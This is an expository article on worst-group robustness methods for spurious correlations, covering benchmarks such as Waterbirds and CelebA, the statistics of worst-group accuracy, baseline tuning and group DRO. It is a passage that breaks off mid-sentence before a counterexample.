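# Worst-group robustness methods for spurious correlations

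## Groups, shortcuts and the worst-served group

Worst-group robustness methods train a classifier to work on every part of its data, including parts too small to noticeably affect its average score. The failure they address usually starts with a spurious correlation, in which an incidental property of the input goes with the right answer in the training data. The classifier comes to rely on that property and then makes mistakes wherever the correlation doesn't hold.

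*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make a decent guess from each hospital's pneumonia rate, using little information from the lungs.

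Most of the core methods date from 2019 to 2023, and much of their vocabulary comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). That vocabulary is still in use. For example, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same definitions to AI agents that run a web search because of a formatting cue in the question, even though the question calls for running code.

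### The bird example

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset in which the shortcut is known in advance. The task is to classify the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. The bird's shape and plumage are the core feature, because they determine the label even when the data change. The background is the spurious attribute. Most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but this link may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on the spurious attribute, such as labeling any bird in front of water a waterbird.

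Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Sorting the sum by group shows how much each one counts. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\bar{\ell}_g$, then

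$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

A group's influence on ERM is its share of the data. In Waterbirds the shares are very unequal.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
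| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

(Readers who check these counts against Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, will find land and water exchanged throughout that paper's table.)

A rule that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%, but it misclassifies every image in the two minority groups, where the usual link between background and bird fails. A rule that uses only the bird and is 90% accurate in every group would have a lower average, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the background rule.

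Worst-group accuracy (WGA) reverses that choice. It is the lowest accuracy over all groups $\mathcal{G}$, usually computed on test data:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g_i$ is the group of example $i$, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The background rule has a WGA of 0% and the bird rule has a WGA of 90%. The worst group is often a minority group, but that depends on the model, because group size plays no part in the formula.

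### Why standard training takes the shortcut

Averaging alone does not force ERM into a shortcut, since a rule that classified every bird correctly would also have a better average than the background rule. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ERM favours the spurious attribute when it is easier to learn than the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it still did well on a fresh test set with the same layout, and its accuracy fell to chance only when the shapes appeared in new places. Testing on a random held-out part of the data, the usual check in machine learning, therefore cannot expose a shortcut unless someone breaks the score down by group.

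Real networks are also more complex than the background-only rule. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it classified every training image correctly in all four groups. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, though ERM's worst-group accuracy varies considerably with tuning. So the network had fitted the minority examples without learning a rule that generalized to new ones.

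Idrissi and colleagues show how a model can fit the minority examples in its training data and still rely on a shortcut. Their artificial problem has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. Their ERM model used the spurious feature to separate the majority groups, then used the noise to memorize the minority examples one by one. The memorized noise doesn't help classify new examples, so the model relies on the spurious feature for those.

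### What makes an attribute spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). The most common objection, found in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Other objections were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could count under several of these headings.

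Waterbirds rests on such a judgement, because its design assumes that the background has no bearing on the kind of bird. That is a reasonable requirement for a classifier, although birdwatchers do use habitat to identify birds. The definition used here, a property that goes with the label in training but need not do so elsewhere, also depends on which other settings are considered. Somebody has to decide which attribute the classifier should do without. WGA is computed over groups based on that decision, so it can stay the same even when the classifier uses a shortcut through an attribute nobody listed.

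### The four standard benchmarks

Four datasets carry most of the published comparisons.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
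| CivilComments (merged version) | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, with ocean or lake scenes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forest as land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups were large enough to measure. The background-only rule would score 50% on that test set, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training shares when they report average test accuracy, which would bring the rule's score back to 95%. They point out that an ordinary project would have a validation set as skewed as its training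 set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong, but keeps them so that results stay comparable.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. In its training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Knowing only a person's gender does not improve on always guessing "not blond", which is the best guess for both women and men and is right 85.1% of the time. But a model may count a male face as evidence against blond hair, and so predict "not blond" even when the hair looks blond. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average test accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on its worst group. Hill and colleagues use "minority group" for the smaller group within each class, so the term includes the 66,874 men who are not blond, even though they are the second-largest group in the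 dataset.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers were given a first sentence and wrote one second sentence of each type. A quick way to contradict a statement is to negate it, so negation became a shortcut for predicting contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common class.

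The group labels for MultiNLI record only whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76.1% of the training pairs with one of these words and 30.0% of those without. But only about 7% of pairs contain such a word, so the shortcut is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds and covers a small part of what Gururangan and colleagues' classifier exploited. In Sagawa and colleagues' test, ERM had an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

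CivilComments is a collection of comments on online articles, which crowd workers rated for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier may treat a mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, pairs each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, to make 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group.

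Without the split by label, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse about the other. ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst of the 16 groups.

Other researchers merge the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups that do not overlap. Hill and colleagues use the merged version, while *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) keeps the 16 groups. WGAs from the two versions are not comparable, because merging can hide low accuracy on one identity behind higher accuracy on the others. For one set of models in *WILDS*, accuracy on non-toxic comments ranged from 72.2% for those mentioning Black people to 92.6% for those mentioning Christians, but the merged version puts all of these comments in one group.

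Researchers still use CivilComments and MultiNLI, though they have moved on from the models they first tested on them. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses both to measure worst-group gains from rewording language models' prompts. But results depend on the choice of benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another.

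### Four levels of label supply

Group labels say which group each example belongs to, and the methods a project can use depend on their availability. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which need these labels. The effort of labelling varies with the attribute. A word search labels MultiNLI in seconds, but people had to read the comments to label CivilComments.

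In the most generous case, every training example has a group label. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs these labels throughout training because it minimizes the loss of the worst group. The finished model does not use group labels to make predictions. For CelebA, training requires group labels for 162,770 faces.

When only a small held-out set has group labels, a project can train the network by ERM on everything else and use the labels in a short second stage. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this by refitting the network's final layer on held-out data in which all groups are the same size. Hill and colleagues use about 9,900 faces, half of CelebA's validation set, for the second stage. Roughly 91 of those faces are blond men.

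Some methods train without group labels and need them only in the validation data, to choose hyperparameters and a stopping point. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model briefly, takes its errors as a sign of where the shortcut fails, and repeats the misclassified examples when training the final model. Papers often describe such methods as working without group information, but this is true only of the training step. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method in their comparison, including plain ERM, relied on a group-labelled validation set for model selection.

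Finally, there may be no group labels anywhere. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods under several of these conditions, notes that choosing models by worst-group accuracy on validation data then becomes choosing by worst-class accuracy, because the classes are the only known groups.

Worst-class accuracy can fail to detect a shortcut, as the Waterbirds counts show. On data with the training set's proportions, the background-only rule correctly classifies 3,498 of 3,682 landbirds and 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds, which is 95.0% in both classes. On the official validation set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds, the same rule drops to about 50% in both classes, which makes the shortcut obvious. A method tested on Waterbirds "without group labels" may therefore still benefit from them, because Sagawa and colleagues used the groups to build the validation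 set.

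## Measuring worst-group accuracy and setting a fair baseline

Researchers who suspect a shortcut should start by training an ordinary ERM model and measuring its accuracy on each group separately. The worst group is often so small that its accuracy can shift by several points by chance. The ERM model's worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on tuning, so any gain measured over it does too.

### Group accuracies and their average

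*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports all four group accuracies on Waterbirds for an ERM model and a second model trained on rebalanced data.

| Group | Test images | Share of training set | ERM | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 73.0% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 3.8% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 1.2% | 57.3% | 80.8% |
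| Waterbird on water | 642 | 22.0% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Plain test average | | | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Average at training proportions | | | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The last row applies Sagawa and colleagues' weighting by training share to the group accuracies $\hat{a}_g$:

$$\text{average at training proportions} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\hat{a}_g$$

Whether rebalancing helped overall depends on which average is used. The model improved by 3.1 points on the plain average, which Kumar reports, but it would do one point worse on data with the training set's mix of backgrounds. Kumar's average of 85.8% is also not comparable with the averages Sagawa and colleagues report.

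Some papers also report the gap between average accuracy and WGA. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) treats a small gap together with a high WGA as the sign of a robust classifier. The gap means little without the WGA, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. The gap also depends on which average is used. For Kumar's ERM model, it is either 28.5 or 39.7 points.

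Every example in a group has the same label, so group accuracy only measures how often the model recognizes that label. It does not show how often a prediction of "blond" is wrong. *Change is Hard* therefore adds precision, the share of such predictions that are correct, and calibration error, which compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

### The sampling error of a small group

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is $a_g$ and the test set contains $n_g$ independent examples of that group. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

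$$\text{SE}(\hat{a}_g) = \sqrt{\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}$$

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues give group DRO a WGA of 88.9% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That fits the 180 blond men in the test set, a count found in both *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026):

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.889 \times 0.111}{180}} \approx 0.023$$

A rough 95% interval runs from 84.3% to 93.5%. In the same comparison, a simpler method that gives rare groups more weight scored 83.3%. The two models classified 160 and 150 photographs correctly, so the 5.6-point difference is ten photographs. Because both models classified the same photographs, the better test counts those that only one model got right.

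The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The validation set has only 133, which raises the standard deviation to 2.6 points. If the validation set were as skewed as the training set, it would have about 14, and the standard deviation would be 8 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* deliberately uses skewed validation data, arguing that balanced validation sets overstate how robust a method will be in practice.

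The number after a "±" often measures the spread between training runs rather than the uncertainty from a small test group. *SAGE*, which proposes adding generated images to the training data, reports a WGA of 44.6 ± 0.3% for its ERM baseline on CelebA. The 0.3 is the spread over three training runs, whereas the binomial formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points. More runs would not reduce the 3.7, because every run is scored on the same 180 men. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), on training models from pairwise preferences, generates new data for every random seed, so the spread between seeds also includes variation from sampling the data.

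### Why the minimum is too low and the best run too high

Taking the minimum over groups adds an error of its own. If $a_g$ is the true accuracy and $\hat{a}_g$ an unbiased measurement of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat{a}_g\right] \le \min_g a_g$$

A group that scores low by chance pulls the measured worst-group accuracy down, but a group that scores high by chance cannot pull it up as much, because another group then becomes the worst. If four groups of 180 examples each all have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected minimum is about 87.7%. With 16 such groups, it is about 86%.

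The bias nearly vanishes when one group's accuracy is far below the rest, as is common under ERM. It is largest when all groups have about the same accuracy, which is what robustness methods aim for. Measured gains can therefore be slightly too small.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the corresponding problem in measures of disparity, such as the difference between the best and worst group. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried overstated the true disparity, and by more when the groups were smaller and more numerous.

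The usual bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, doesn't solve this because it adds a second layer of noise to the first. In a simulation with 100 equally accurate groups, Lum and colleagues computed ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups 1,000 times, and none contained the true value. Their correction subtracts both layers of noise, but it applies to the variance, not the minimum. For WGA, one option is to pick the worst group on validation data and report that group's test accuracy. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but it will be too high for WGA if another group is really the worst.

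Reporting the best of many runs overstates worst-group accuracy. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 90% on blond men, and we pick the one that scores highest on the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set. If the models' errors were independent, that score would be about 5 percentage points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because models tend to misclassify the same faces, but the winning validation score is still too high to use as an estimate of performance.

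A separate test set removes this bias as long as nobody uses it to choose among runs. Idrissi and colleagues choose among runs using validation data and report test accuracy. *Change is Hard* also retrains the selected configuration with three different seeds, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run.

### How far the ERM baseline moves

Published WGAs for ERM differ widely on the same benchmarks. The table includes the baseline from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which introduced DFR. All the models start from the same pretrained image network, ResNet-50.

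| Source of ERM result | Training and selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass through the data | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Small search, selected on validation WGA | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Kumar | Trained to convergence, one seed | 57.3% | Not tested |
| *SAGE* | Settings taken from Sagawa and colleagues, three runs | 73.2% | 44.6% |
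| Kirichenko and colleagues | No group labels in training or selection | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| *Change is Hard* | 16 configurations, selected on worst-class accuracy | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 configurations, selected on validation WGA | 85.5% | 79.7% |

The lowest scores are due to short training. After one pass through Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average accuracy of 93.8%. Training to convergence added only 3.5 points to average accuracy but 53.3 points to worst-group accuracy, so almost any method looks good against a baseline stopped after one pass.

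When Idrissi and colleagues selected their ERM models by average validation accuracy instead of WGA, test WGA fell by 15.6 points on average over four benchmarks. Choosing only among models with weak regularization (little weight decay and no early stopping) lowered test WGA by 9.4 points.

But selection on WGA cannot fully explain the improvement, since Sagawa and colleagues also used it and reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds. They searched over a few penalty strengths and the stopping point, always with batches of 128 images. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and tried batches of 2 to 128 images. Their best Waterbirds configuration used batches of 4 and stopped after about 257 passes. On CelebA the best batch size was 128, so small batches cannot explain the improvement there. Because they drew random combinations of settings, their results do not isolate the effect of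 each setting.

Some of the spread remains unexplained. *SAGE* reports the same training hyperparameters as Sagawa and colleagues but a WGA 13 points higher on Waterbirds, about three times the standard deviation across its own runs. Kumar's 57.3%, however, is close enough to 60.0% that the choice of seed could explain the difference.

The baseline also depends on decisions that researchers may not think of as tuning. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models generally have higher WGA, but only with suitable class balancing. Some forms of class balancing raised WGA early in training, but the gain disappeared later.

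Claimed gains depend on the baseline. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 27.7 points. When Idrissi and colleagues gave each method 50 configurations, the difference was 1.6 points. The method in *SAGE*, a newer paper, reaches 85.7% on CelebA, which is 41.1 points above that paper's own ERM baseline but only 6.0 points above Idrissi and colleagues'.

Neither of those two baselines is quite a fair comparison for *SAGE*. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose their ERM model, while *SAGE* uses none for training or selection. *Change is Hard* reports 57.6% for a tuned ERM model selected without group labels, and *SAGE* improves on that by 28.1 points. A fair baseline has the same pretrained network, search budget and access to labels as the method under test.

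### Testing whether the model relies on the attribute

A low WGA shows that a model fails on a group. The suspected shortcut may be the cause, but the examples in that group may also be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. To test for the shortcut, researchers can change the spurious attribute, leave the core feature alone and check whether the predictions change.

Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. Their ERM model's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds were causing most of its errors on the worst group. The accuracy of a model trained without any minority examples rose from 38.4% to 94%.

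However, they also trained a model only on birds against grey backgrounds, so this training could not teach it which background goes with which bird. Its WGA on the original test images was 75.2%, hardly better than the ERM model's. Backgrounds can evidently distract even a model that never learned the shortcut, and removing them helps both models.

Swapping backgrounds can separate the two explanations. A tester pastes each bird onto both land and water and records how often the prediction changes and in which direction. If the model relies on the shortcut, its predictions should shift towards the kind of bird that usually appears on the new background, whereas distraction alone would not produce such a consistent shift.

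Kirichenko and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad object classes. A baseline classifier was about 92% accurate when the objects were on a black background and about 86% accurate when they were on backgrounds from other images. Attributes such as gender are harder to swap than backgrounds because editing a face may change more than one property.

*Selective Tie Learning* computes a score by isolating the part of a model's preference between two options that comes from the spurious attributes, then squaring it. Because of the squaring, a model overcorrected to lean against the attribute also gets a high score. Worst-group accuracy could show the resulting errors, but not what caused them.

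For whole datasets, Bell and colleagues propose a statistic that compares an ERM model with a model trained on reweighted groups. It uses the probability that each model gives to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group, given its inputs $X$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to predict. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues checked the statistic by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise or plain grey, and $K$ fell. For MultiNLI, $K$ is −0.15 even though ERM's accuracy varies considerably between groups, so negation words are probably not the main reason for the low WGA. The statistic needs reliable group labels. It describes a dataset and a type of model, so it cannot replace a swap test on the classifier that a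 project plans to use.

Bell and colleagues also require evidence that ERM fails on a benchmark before anyone uses the benchmark to compare remedies. ImageNetBG, a background benchmark in their study, did not meet this condition because ERM's accuracy hardly differed between groups.

### What to report with a WGA

A reported WGA should come with the name of the worst group and its size in the training, validation and test data. Different versions of a dataset can also share a name. MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog photographs, has 2,276 training images in *Change is Hard*, where ERM's WGA is 82.1%, and 1,024 in *SAGE*, where it is 64.2%. The *SAGE* test set contains only cats and dogs on shelves, a background absent from training, so each class has one group and WGA is the same as worst-class accuracy.

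Authors should also give the number of seeds, what changed between them, and whether the "±" is a spread over runs or a binomial standard deviation. They should report the tuning budget by listing the settings and ranges they searched for every method, including ERM. Budgets vary widely. Idrissi and colleagues trained 250 models for each method and dataset, while the procedure in *Change is Hard* needs 19 for each method, dataset and level of label access.

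Finally, a report should say which examples had group labels at each stage, including when choosing the stopping point. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this. Some of the methods it compares can train without group labels, but it states that it chose every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy.

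## Training with a group label on every example: group DRO

ERM weights each group by its fixed share of the training data. When every training example has a group label, group DRO can instead adjust these weights during training, increasing the weight fastest for the group with the highest loss.

### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, which represents the test conditions a model might encounter. One common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training data, but a large set of this kind includes implausible distributions, and guarding against them makes the model too conservative.

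Sagawa and colleagues built the set from groups instead. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and there are $m$ groups, the set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

Each mixture is a test population with the same groups in different proportions. Its expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses $L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on one group, so

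$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right] = \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Guarding against every possible mix of groups is therefore the same as guarding against the worst group. The true $L_g$ is unknown, so group DRO uses the average training loss $\bar{\ell}_g$ of each group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

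Group size does not appear in this formula. The derivation also assumes that each group has the same distribution in the test data as in training and that only the group proportions change.

### The online algorithm

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and shifts the weights gradually. With batches that contain all the groups, one update has three steps:

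1. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss: $q'_g = q_g \exp(\eta_q \bar{\ell}_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
2. Divide by the total so that the weights again sum to 1: $q_g = q'_g / \sum_h q'_h$.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and have the losses below, and that $\eta_q = 1$.

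| Group | Loss | Exponential of loss | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The weighted loss is now 1.08, and waterbirds on land account for about three quarters of it. Under ERM, the same four losses would average 0.17, and waterbirds on land would account for only 11% of that.

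If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the last weight to 0.74. The weights depend on the sum of each group's past losses, so a group that has had a high loss for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it improves. The weights stop changing once every group that still has weight has the same loss. Step sizes in practice are much smaller than 1. The default for group DRO in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* is 0.01, so the shift in the table would take 100 updates.

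Sagawa and colleagues proved that a version of this algorithm converges. At each step, it draws one group with equal probability for all groups, then one example from that group, and raises only that group's weight. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, non-negative and at most $B_\ell$, with gradients no longer than $B_\nabla$. The parameters must stay in a convex set and within distance $B_\Theta$ of the origin. After $T$ steps, the average of all the parameter vectors so far has a worst-group loss that exceeds the best achievable one by an expected amount of at most

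$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and the bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

Group DRO takes modestly longer to run than ordinary training (ERM), though estimates differ. Sagawa and colleagues put the difference at less than 5%, while the embedding-regularization paper reports 0.092 seconds per iteration for group DRO and 0.065 for ERM, a difference of about 40%.

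### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, and therefore on every group. It is then close to optimal for both ERM and group DRO, and changing the group weights barely changes the training loss. Low test accuracy on a rare group then comes from poor generalization, which neither objective measures.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with both objectives under three regimes. The first used standard settings and ran to convergence. The second raised the weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third stopped early, after one pass through the data on both image benchmarks.

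| Regime | Benchmark | ERM, WGA | Group DRO, WGA | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
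| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings correctly classified 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set, the same number as ERM. Strong weight decay raised this to 156 and early stopping to 159, so the two worked about equally well. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight decay did not.

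Regularization alone does not help the rare groups. With strong weight decay, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the Waterbirds training set, while group DRO's was 97.5%. When a model cannot fit every example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ERM, these errors fall mostly in small groups, where they barely affect the average loss.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for some models the weights make no difference in the end. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. If example $i$ has weight $q_i$ at some step, gradient descent updates the parameters by

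$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i} q_i \left(\langle \theta, x_i \rangle - y_i\right) x_i$$

Each step moves $\theta$ by a linear combination of the inputs $x_i$, whatever the weights. If no input is a linear combination of the others, these steps can reach only one point that fits every label. ERM and any other weighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at that point. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters.

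They extended the result to very wide neural networks and showed that weak regularization barely changes it. If the regularized model can still bring its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With the logistic loss used in classification, the parameters grow without limit, but in linear models their direction still converges to a limit that does not depend on the example weights.

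The theorems assume unlimited training time and either a linear model or an extremely wide, fully connected network. Real training may be some distance from that limit. When Sagawa and colleagues trained two models on Waterbirds with standard settings, both fitted every training image, but the group DRO model scored 16.9 points higher on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, but the gap is much larger than the sampling error, which is about two points on 642 test images. Different seeds or tuning could still explain the gap.

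*Contextures* (2025) points out that the argument also doesn't cover discarding examples, because the end point depends on which examples are in the training set. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss function instead, for example so that the classifier separates small groups by a wider margin.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong weight decay, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group behind at test time. Their remedy is to add an estimate of the expected deterioration to each group's training loss:

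$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ \bar{\ell}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter, and the square root follows the usual form of generalization bounds. With $C = 2$, the adjustment is $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.267$ for the 56 waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.034$ for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups have equal adjusted losses when the training loss for the waterbirds is 0.233 lower than for the landbirds.

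The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so in ERM it would only add a constant to the average loss. In group DRO, it changes which group is the worst and how fast each group's weight grows. It cannot replace regularization, because a group with no training loss gives no gradient, however large its weight.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, WGA rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, which amounts to two more photographs classified correctly in the worst group. $C = 2$ worked best on the Waterbirds validation set. At $C = 4$, the model overcompensated, doing better on the small groups and worse on the large ones.

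### Why fixed weights may not be enough

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the group DRO solution also minimizes some fixed weighted average of the losses. This doesn't make it simpler to train with fixed weights, because finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Their counterexample has two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The following losses have this property:

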